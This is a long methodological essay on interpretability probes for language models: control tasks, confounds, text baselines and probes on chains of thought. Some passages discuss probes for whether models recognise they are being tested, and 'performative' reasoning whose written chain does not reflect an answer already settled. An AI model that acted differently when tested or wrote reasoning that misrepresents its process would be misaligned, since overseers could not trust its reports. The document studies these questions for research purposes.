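A control task can measure memorisation only if its random labels are not drawn separately for each example, a detail that recent descriptions sometimes omit. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If each example gets its own random label, the control score on held-out data is just chance, so selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance.

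Selectivity has the same scale problem as raw accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. For the control, it swapped whole label sequences between inputs, so the control probe could learn only which labels are common at each position.

| Tracked state | Real score | Control score | Selectivity | Share of control errors removed |
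|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nested brackets | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Order of three objects (transformer) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The probe for odd or even scored almost perfectly but had the lowest selectivity, because its control score could not fall below one half. The last column divides selectivity by one minus the control score, which puts the three tasks on the same scale.

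Voita and Titov tested description length on the part-of-speech task and its control. On ELMo's layer 0, which contains a fixed vector for each word, their nonlinear probe was more accurate on the control's arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was much longer for the arbitrary tags (302 kilobits against 173), because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths at this layer, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight cases, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

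### What the control score depends on

Scores on a control task depend on the language model as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn such a task, since arbitrary tags are of no use in language modelling. Li and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The logistic regression probe scored 48.8% on GPT-2 but 35.8% on the copy, and a larger probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%. Training had made words easier to identify, which helped the probes memorise each word's tag.

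Because of this dependence, selectivity can disagree with other measures of how much a probe learns by itself. Li and colleagues also tried a method that learns a set of vectors to place before the input and uses GPT-2 itself to predict the part of speech. It had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, scoring 94.3% on the real task and 74.5% on the control. But it learned the least by itself when measured on the random copy of GPT-2, where it scored only 13.1%, barely better than always giving the most common tag, while the other two reached 39% and 48%. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is powerful, that the hidden states make individual words easy to recognise, or both.

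Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on other grounds. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves a control task as well as any probe can, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, they argue, and there is no reason to penalise it. They prefer to keep the real labels and degrade the hidden state instead. A control function c turns the state h into something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is

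gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

In practice, they estimate it as the probe's loss on c(h) minus its loss on h.

For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden states and 0.39 with fixed word vectors, a gain of 0.16. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on the rest of the sentence, the losses were 0.45 and 1.00, a gain of 0.55. BERT's states removed a slightly larger share of the uncertainty about parts of speech (94%) than about grammatical relations (90%), but most of the information they provided about parts of speech was already available from the word alone. Similarly, with "red" and "cold", the simple variable might have the higher score but the lower gain.

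Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two kinds of control, changing the labels and changing the representations, are equivalent ways to choose a probe, as long as the control is random. For reasoning variables, finding a suitable control is harder than choosing between the two kinds. Belinkov points out that Hewitt and Liang's method suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. The word "red" recurs in thousands of puzzles and can have the same arbitrary label each time. A complete puzzle may occur only once, so a control for it needs some other feature that recurs.

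### A control for reasoning traces

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, that feature is a token's position in the chain of thought. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including school arithmetic, logical deduction and sports knowledge. Each model answered every question twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer.

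The researchers then transplanted each token's hidden state from the chain into the direct-answer run, replacing the state at the last prompt position in the same layer. They labelled the transplanted state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. With up to 400 tokens per chain, this produced about 1.8 million labelled states per layer for Llama and 2.2 million for Qwen. Most states failed in both models, though Qwen's recovered the answer more often (28% on average across tasks) than Llama's.

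The researchers trained a separate linear probe on these labels for each task, and the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. However, earlier tokens in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by estimating a state's position in the chain, without detecting anything about the answer.

Two control tasks measure how well a probe could do using position alone. The origin control gives all states at a given position in the chain the same random label, drawn so that the overall share of recovering states stays the same. For example, all states at the 40th token might be labeled "recovering" and all those at the 41st "failed". A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 30% of the states at the 40th token were labeled "recovering",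 30% still are, but the labels are now assigned to questions at random. A probe can then do no better than learn the share of recovering states at each position.

The control probes used the same question splits and penalties as the real ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
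| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that position was readable to some extent, but position accounts for only a small part of the real score. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The weakest result was for Qwen on a set of questions about causes, with an AUROC of 0.52 and a selectivity of 0.04.

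Probes trained on one task also scored above 0.5 on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model. The average score was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, so the shared signal is much weaker than the signal within a task.

The within-position control moves labels between questions, so it removes differences between questions as well as differences between states. It therefore doesn't rule out that a probe does well by recognising the kind of question the model finds easy, which could happen if some questions have many recovering states and others very few. Shuffling the labels within each question would test this, because each question would keep its own success rate.

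The study also used the labels to change the models' answers. For each question, the researchers took the average of the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed states, and rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%. With a chain of thought, Llama scored 69% and Qwen 77%. The rotated models wrote about 19 tokens per question, roughly a tenth as many as with a chain of thought.

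These gains come from directions built with knowledge of the correct answer, since a state counts as recovering only if it has already made the model give that answer. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The result shows that changing one hidden state can produce a correct answer, but not how to find the right change for a new question.

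### A matched design for the Max puzzle

Many of these corrections become unnecessary if a researcher chooses the variables so that they differ in as little as possible besides the reasoning they require. The Max puzzle needs two more rules for this:

Max is red. Red things are round. Blue things are square. Round things are cold. Square things are warm. Is Max cold?

The researcher makes three changes independently, which gives eight versions. Max can be red or blue, "round" and "square" can be swapped in the colour rules, and "cold" and "warm" can be swapped in the shape rules. Max is red in four versions, round in four and cold in four. Max is cold in half of the versions where Max is red, so colour alone does not predict the conclusion. All versions have the same length and, apart from Max's colour, contain the same words.

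Replacing Max with 250 different names, each a single token, produces 2,000 puzzles. The researcher puts 150 names in the training set, 50 in the validation set and 50 in the test set, and runs the model once on each puzzle. Every comparison then uses the same hidden states:

| | Red | Round | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to apply | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
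| Training puzzles | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Test puzzles | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The researcher trains the probes for all three variables on the same layers and token positions, chooses their penalties from the same range, and uses the validation set to select which layer and position to report for each variable. Training scores are useless for this comparison because a probe on the Llama model can fit arbitrary labels on 4,097 puzzles, far more than the 1,200 used here. The researcher should also keep the puzzles that the model answers incorrectly, since dropping them could upset the balance. For example, if the model fails mostly when the answer is "no", most remaining puzzles would have the answer "yes".

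Chance is 50% for every variable, so the accuracies need no correction. Using the same test puzzles also makes the comparison more precise. Miller shows that when two systems answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ SE₁ SE₂)

where ρ is now the correlation between their scores on individual questions. Two probes with accuracies near 85% on 400 puzzles each have a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points if their errors are unrelated and 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5. Since each name appears in eight puzzles, the researcher should cluster the errors by name. It is also worth reporting the accuracy for each version, because a probe that fails on one version will probably fail on it for nearly every name.

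The researcher can also give the eight versions random labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control task does with words. Four versions get "yes" and four get "no", and the labels stay the same for every name. Of the 70 possible labelings, six are "red", "round", "cold" and their opposites. If a probe predicts most of the other 64 as well as it predicts "cold", it may just be distinguishing the eight versions and memorizing a label for each.

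Among those 64, one labelling is an especially good match for "round". It is "yes" when either Max is red or round things are cold, but not both. Like "round", it is an XOR of two facts in the puzzle, but solving the puzzle never requires it. If "round" is much easier to read than this labelling, then the model's hidden states encode the XOR required for the solution more clearly than the other one. If both are equally easy to read, the score for "round" may come from the same kind of accidental XOR that Marks found in Llama 2.

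## Could the probe be reading format, length or wording instead?

Suppose the puzzles in which Max is cold are a few words longer than the others. A probe for "cold" could then score well by detecting length. Testing on new puzzles would not expose the problem, since the cold puzzles in the test set would be longer too. Training a probe on shuffled labels would not expose it either, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and length. Control tasks would not help, because they measure only memorisation.

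### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* argues that confounds such as task format can account for a perfect probe score. The study used 750 prompts, 250 from each of three benchmarks. The deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, which gives a passage and four possible answers. The inductive problems came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that also have four options. The abductive problems, which involve finding the best explanation, came from αNLI, which gives two observations and two hypotheses to choose between.

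The probes read the last prompt token in Qwen3-14B and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Another probe, trained to identify the dataset, inevitably also reached 100%, because its labels group the prompts in the same way.

The researchers then tried to subtract format from the hidden states. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict each hidden state from the prompt's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then trained new probes on the residuals, the parts of the hidden states that the regression failed to predict. These probes scored about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%, and the researchers concluded that format explains the entire separation.

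### What the subtraction removes

This conclusion does not follow, because subtracting the dataset also subtracts the label. In an ordinary regression on the dataset alone, the prediction for each prompt is the average hidden state of its dataset, so

residual = h − average h for that dataset

The average residual is then zero in all three datasets. With equal numbers of each type, a logistic regression fits best with all its weights at zero, for the same reason as in the XOR example, so the probe's accuracy is at chance. This happens regardless of why the averages differed. If Qwen had a coordinate that was always 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise, the subtraction would make it 0 everywhere. Accuracy would fall to chance even though the coordinate had encoded the type of reasoning perfectly.

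The other two features, option count and response length, don't change this argument, because the dataset already determines the number of options and regressing out response length can only remove more. The ridge penalty makes the subtraction slightly incomplete, but the problem remains. The paper acknowledges that regressing out the dataset may remove real signal. It suggests regressing out only option count and response length, but leaves this for future work.

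The experiment shows that 100% accuracy isn't evidence of distinct types of reasoning, since any difference between the datasets could produce it. But the experiment can't show that format explains all of the accuracy. When the researchers compared only the two datasets with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so the probe could distinguish them without using the number of options. Those datasets still differ in topic, vocabulary and possibly reasoning.

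The reported accuracy of a classifier given only the number of options also looks wrong. Such a classifier should get all 250 two-option prompts and half of the 500 four-option prompts right, or 66.7% in total. The paper reports 33.3%, which is chance, yet describes option count as easy to exploit. The analysis may have recorded the same number of options for every prompt, though the paper mentions no such error.

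The study offers separate evidence that Qwen reasons similarly on all three datasets. It compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. The paper treats this as barely above chance (33.3%), but if the figure covers all 750 prompts, the gap is about five standard errors. The gap could reflect differences in reasoning or only differences in topic. The labels are also doubtful, because many science questions in ARC may require recall or deduction as much as induction.

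### Steering on a handful of questions

The study also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The vector was the difference between the average hidden states of two reasoning types. The researchers added it at layer 32 on up to 15 questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly, and counted how many it then got right. The rate was 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

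p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

This result is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. On 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers, and the random average is just under five. With only 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to score higher than all 20 to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even a larger test with the same result would not be evidence that the probe reads format rather than reasoning. The difference between two datasets' averages includes everything that distinguishes them, including any difference in reasoning. Even if the model had a distinct state for abduction, there is no particular reason to expect that pushing it towards that state would correct a wrong answer.

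A better test would use the same material for every type of reasoning. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by pairing 216 abductive problems with 216 deductive ones, built from simple sentences of the same forms. In the Max puzzle, "Red things are round" and "Max is red" lead by deduction to "Max is round". If the second sentence is "Max is round" instead, abduction suggests that Max is red. A probe could not tell such problems apart by topic, length or number of options, but it could still do so by detecting which half of the rule the second sentence repeats.

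### Two scores with the same accuracy

A probe can also read the right variable and a confound at the same time. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, illustrates this with two scores. Let T be 1 if Max is cold and N be 1 if Max is red. Here N is a nuisance, a property that may vary together with the target but is distinct from it. One probe outputs T and the other outputs T + αN, with α = 0.5 in this example:

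| Max is | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| cold and red | 1 | 1.5 |
| cold and not red | 1 | 1 |
| not cold but red | 0 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every cold puzzle above every other puzzle, so both have an AUROC of 1. Only T + 0.5N changes when Max's colour changes and the conclusion stays the same. Klein uses three measures to detect this:

LEAK = the average, over T = 0 and T = 1, of |AUROC of the score for N − 0.5|

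CONFLICT = AUROC of the score for T, using only examples where T and N differ

CF_N = (average change in the score when an edit flips only N) / (average gap in the score between T = 1 and T = 0)

For the score T, LEAK and CF_N are both 0 and CONFLICT is 1. For T + 0.5N, LEAK and CF_N are both 0.5 and CONFLICT is still 1. In this noiseless example, a score of T + αN would give a LEAK of 0.5 for any positive α, and CONFLICT would stay at 1 until α reached 1, so only CF_N measures how much the nuisance N contributes.

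To measure CF_N on real text, Klein needed pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, people had already written edits that changed the opinion of the food but not of the service. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model changed the person's gender by editing pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For Amazon reviews, the edits added or removed either negation or references to the writer. Klein kept only the edits that two language models judged acceptable (between 41% and 93% of them). Klein compared the effects of these edits with those of placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms.

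Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes in each setting, varying the layer, fitting method and penalty. In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. The last column of the table covers only the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Range of CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 |
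| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 |

Equally accurate probes for occupation differed almost fivefold in their sensitivity to gender. In the restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score at least halfway from one class to the other. The typical placebo edit moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

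The correlation in the training data was mainly responsible. The first person is about equally common in negative and positive ordinary Amazon reviews, but the probes relied on it more than on negation, which is more common in negative reviews. When Klein trained probes on data without the correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared, except in some probes on restaurant reviews. If the correlation can't be removed, it helps to choose the probe with the highest CONFLICT score instead of the highest AUROC. In the settings where the usual choice was sensitive to the nuisance, this lowered CF_N by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average.

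Klein's targets are sentiment and occupation, so the results don't show how badly nuisances affect probes for logical conclusions. But the edited-text test should be easier to run on logic puzzles, because the researcher can work out the correct answer after every edit without judges. In the eight-version Max puzzle, changing Max from red to blue while swapping "round" and "square" in the colour rules leaves Max round and cold. A probe that reads only the conclusion should give the same score before and after these edits.

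### Baselines that see only the text

A surface baseline is a predictor that sees only the text, or simple features of it, and never the hidden states. The most common one in this work is TF-IDF with logistic regression. It counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that appear in many prompts, and predicts the label from a weighted sum of the results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule, counting a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that

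best probe accuracy − best baseline accuracy

is positive. Its baselines include the most common label, TF-IDF on words and word pairs, and features such as length, digits, commas and capital letters.

The gap between probes and text baselines varies with the target. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe for sentiment had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts. Word counts do badly on phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning differs from what the individual words suggest. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the operation in each part of a model's written reasoning. The probes beat the text baselines overall in three models, but a text baseline was slightly better at detecting where a model breaks a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for this.

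*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a harder comparison, on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes predicted which capabilities each query required, on three scales. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were correct on all three scales for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for predictions from word counts, short phrases and sentence embeddings.

Without a text baseline, even a modest result is hard to interpret. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes on three small GPT-2 models to tell sentiment, addition and factual questions apart. Accuracy was 60% to 73%. They concluded that representations become more "task-aware" with scale, although the smallest model beat the middle one. They report no text baseline, and a classifier based on the presence of digits could probably have picked out the addition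 problems.

For a reasoning variable, the baseline should be able to find shortcuts but not do the reasoning. In the eight-version Max puzzle, logistic regression on word counts would score 100% on "red" and about 50% on "cold". A large language model fine-tuned on the same text might learn to solve the puzzle, so its success would not show that the probe was reading wording.

### Correctness before the answer

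A strong text baseline is more useful when the text does not yet determine the label. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. The outcome was not yet fixed because the model chose later tokens partly at random. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin used only responses that had not stated an answer by that point, and 45 of the 412 in the test set ended up wrong.

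| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reading the text | 0.770 |

The probe beat word counts, but it did not beat every text-based classifier. However, DeBERTa's result depended heavily on how the responses were labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

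Part of the probe's success came from detecting hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, a predictor using the model's confidence and simple facts about the question scored 0.681, almost the same as one using the hidden states (0.683). Combining all of these inputs raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

To rule out differences in question difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, and TF-IDF did so in 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually reached its answer sooner. The probe scored the correct response higher in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the others. Both methods may therefore have been detecting signs that the model was about to answer too quickly.

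In one of Kirin's earlier tests, on school maths problems, the length of the text shown to the probe could reveal the label. Kirin cut each response at the answer line or where the correct number first appeared, whichever came first, so that the probe could not see the answer. But only responses containing the correct number could be cut at that number, so the length of the remaining text depended on whether the response was right.

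### A target that the text gives away

In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), the text baseline clearly outperformed the probe. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a branching network of paths and chose between two starting moves, A and B. Sion tested whether the model's hidden state just before the answer also encoded the path it did not choose. The probe's original target was the end of that path, but in all 300 examples checked, this was the place with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion therefore replaced it with an intermediate stop on the same path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

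Sion scored the probe on pairs of related networks, counting a pair as correct only if both predictions were right. Random guessing would succeed in 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline using seven text features and the model's own choice succeeded in 19.5%.

The information may still have been present. The probe matched the hidden state against a fixed vector for each candidate's name, and later checks showed that it couldn't even identify stops printed in the prompt. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's own hidden states over those names, the success rate rose to about 69%. But only two stops were at the relevant depth, one on each path, and identifying the stop on the chosen path and then picking the other succeeded in 82% of pairs. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model encoded the unchosen path separately.

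Sion then built pairs of networks in which the model's choice, the candidates and their hidden states were identical, but the correct continuation of the unchosen path was different. Any method that used only those shared features could be right at most half the time. The probe scored 52.1% (p = 0.18). It no longer failed at everything, since it could now identify a stop on the chosen path among 12 candidates with 89% accuracy. Sion concludes that this probe didn't detect the unchosen path, which is a weaker claim than that the model doesn't represent it.

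### Splitting by question and by template

Shortcuts can also arise when the training and test sets contain similar examples. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to tell whether a passage contradicted what the model had memorised. Each passage with a contradiction was paired with an almost identical one without. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe at layer 8 then scored 24.4% on this two-way task, because the training example most similar to a test example often had the opposite label. When both members of each pair were kept in the same set, the probe scored 56%.

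If near-copies have the same label, a random split inflates the score instead. Kirin reports this error in earlier work on Ouro, where several training examples came from each source item. Splitting by question fixes the error, but the test questions may still share a template with the training questions. The Max design in the previous section has this weakness because it tests the probe on new names but not on new sentences.

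Researchers can test for this by holding out whole templates or situations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* sorts its stories into eight settings, such as a company or a laboratory, trains each probe on seven and tests it on the eighth. It also keeps Chinese and English versions in separate runs, so that a probe never trains on a translation of a test story. The format study could not have held out a dataset this way because without αNLI, for example, the probe would have had no abductive examples to learn from.

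### Counterbalanced premises

Grouped splits don't help if the same shortcut works in every group. Counterbalancing removes a shortcut by making it equally common under each label. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, did this for arguments built around one rule. With the rule "If Max is red, then Max is round", the four basic forms are:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
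|---|---|---|
| Max is red | Max is round | Yes |
| Max is not red | Max is not round | No |
| Max is round | Max is red | No |
| Max is not round | Max is not red | Yes |

Validity here is the XOR of which half of the rule the second premise concerns and whether the premise affirms or denies that half. Neither of these simple variables predicts validity by itself. Kean and Boix-Adsera also included rules with a negated second half, such as "If Max is red, then Max is not round", which brought the number of argument forms to eight. They combined these forms with 14 families of templates, 48 sets of content, and both real and invented words, for a total of 10,720 arguments. The invented words prevent a probe from using real-world plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) discusses how language models tend to confuse plausibility with validity.

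Linear probes could read both simple variables and validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and by layer 24 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. This is much better evidence about reasoning than the format study's 100%, because single words and the number of options can't reveal the label. But the prompt always used 1 for "valid" and 2 for "invalid", and the models were nearly always right, so a probe near the end of the prompt could be reading the answer the model is about to give. Swapping the meanings of 1 and 2 in half of the prompts would separate validity from the answer.

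Another form of counterbalancing keeps the facts the same and changes only the question. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave models a list of eight names, each with a task, and asked for the task of each name in turn without changing the list. A probe that detected only which words were present, or which came last, would give the same answer every time and be right one time in eight. The probes did better than this in 15 of 16 models, with accuracies as high as 98%. Finding the answer takes only one lookup, but the same control would work for a puzzle about Max and Tom that asks first whether Max is cold and then whether Tom is.

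### Does the probe work with new wording?

A probe that reads the conclusion should still work if "Red things are round" is reworded as "Anything red is round". Jayabahu's probes for the inferred bit passed this kind of test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how badly a probe can perform when it depends on one wording.

Noël studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is taking a test. Researchers usually build these probes without training a classifier. They subtract the average hidden state on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then check how well the resulting direction separates new prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 ways around the same task text. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995,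 where 1 means the same direction. For directions built from different pairs of wordings, the similarity was 0.37.

The wording also determined whether probe scores appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of wordings. Two published studies had disagreed about its sign, and both results fell within that range. Adding more test questions would not have resolved the disagreement. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison of models would need about nine pairs of wordings, even on generous assumptions.

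The prompts used to score these probes also had a confound. Counts of individual words alone separated the "test" prompts from the "ordinary use" ones with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions containing words such as "choices", while the others were real user requests. Noël's results don't show whether models recognise tests, and they concern directions built from averages instead of trained classifiers. But a reasoning probe built from a single template could have the same problem, so training on several templates is safer.

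Successful transfer to new text should also be compared with the performance of random directions, because a random direction can separate a particular set of examples by chance. Yen applied the probe for contradictions, without retraining, to claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies containing a false year. At the last layer, the probe separated 108 claims in which the model had restored the true year from 62 in which it had copied the false one, with an AUROC of 0.98. But 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. After correction for the 21 layers tested, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer. Even there, it no longer beat them when Yen drew the random directions to match how the claims' hidden states varied.

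## What can probes read while a model writes out its reasoning?

Suppose a model solves the Max puzzle by writing "Max is red, so Max is round. Max is round, so Max is cold." Before it writes the first word, "cold" is a reasoning variable. After the last word, "cold" is in the text, and reading it is no harder than reading "red". In between, the answer becomes easier to guess from the text, since a model that has just written "so Max is round" will almost certainly write "cold" soon. A probe on a growing chain of thought therefore has to predict the answer better than a reader who sees the same text up to the same token.

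The labels usually change as well. In most studies of written reasoning, probes predict the model's eventual answer or whether that answer will be right. The prompt doesn't fully determine either, because models usually generate tokens partly at random.

### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its unfinished chain of thought. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

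Their main tool was an attention probe, which pools the hidden states of all tokens so far. In its basic form, it has a learned vector q that decides how much each token i counts:

wᵢ = softmax(q · hᵢ), taken over all tokens so far

p = softmax(W(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) + b)

They trained one such probe per layer on MMLU chains cut at random points. They compared it with forced answering, in which they cut the chain, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the start of an answer, and checked which of the four letters the model favoured. They also gave the question and the unfinished chain to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This monitor had to name the option the chain was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

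On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well above chance from the start of the chain, long before the monitor could. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. The probe's confidence didn't change as R1 then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved together.

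To quantify the contrast, they measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain than the accuracy of the other two methods:

| Model and test | Monitor against probe | Monitor against forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If two accuracy curves end at the same accuracy, the average difference in their slopes is the gap between them at the start, so this index mostly measures the probe's early lead. For gpt-oss, the index on GPQA is still about half its value on MMLU, a much weaker contrast than for R1.

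The monitor's instructions forbid it to solve the question, so its late start shows only that the chain had not stated an answer before then. The hidden states may still contain only information that a reader could work out. The comparison lacks a baseline in which a strong model answers from the question alone. Such a model could answer most MMLU questions, and because R1 is usually right, it would also predict most of R1's answers.

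Forced answering needs no outside reader. Its success on MMLU suggests that R1 could have answered most of these questions immediately. But a forced answer that is correct at one point in the chain can become wrong later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test for arithmetic, counting a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later cutoff point. By this test, models usually committed near the end of the chain. The paper warns that an answer a probe can read early may not be the one the model favours at that point.

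Cutting a reasoning chain after every step takes a lot of compute, so *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains probes to detect in a single pass when the model commits to an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal signs of commitment coincided with the answer appearing in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

### Why the linear probe failed

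Boppana and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on single tokens. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer for R1 on MMLU, averaged over all positions in the chain.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |
| Random guess among four options | 25% |

The linear probe had to use the same weights at every token in the chain, including commas and filler words. Its failure shows that no single direction marks the answer at every token. The answer could still be linearly readable at a few tokens, since the attention probe ends in a weighted sum and its nonlinear part only determines which tokens count. Testing this would require a linear probe at one well-chosen position. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses such a probe on yes-or-no questions,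 always at the last token before the chain begins.

One of the paper's captions nevertheless describes the answer as linearly decodable from layer 20 of R1. The 31.85% result doesn't support that wording. By the definition used so far, the answer is decodable by an attention probe.

Boppana and colleagues conclude from the random labels that the probe does not work out part of the answer itself. This is weak evidence, since any probe trained on random labels should fail on new questions. The probe's size is a better argument, because it is far too small to store the facts needed for unseen questions in 57 subjects, so that knowledge must come from R1.

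### Stopping the chain early

If the answer is readable long before the chain ends, the rest of the chain may be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain when the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the interpretability company where most of the team works, gives these results:

| Model and test | Tokens saved | Share of the original accuracy kept |
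|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The figure above 100% is probably noise, since the GPQA test used only 157 questions. The savings on MMLU fit the idea that much of the text there contributes little to the answer. The savings on GPQA are weaker evidence that the probe detected anything the text didn't show. The monitor's accuracy rose along with the probe's, so a program that read only the text might have stopped at about the same point, though Boppana and colleagues did not test one.

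### The final answer or the next word?

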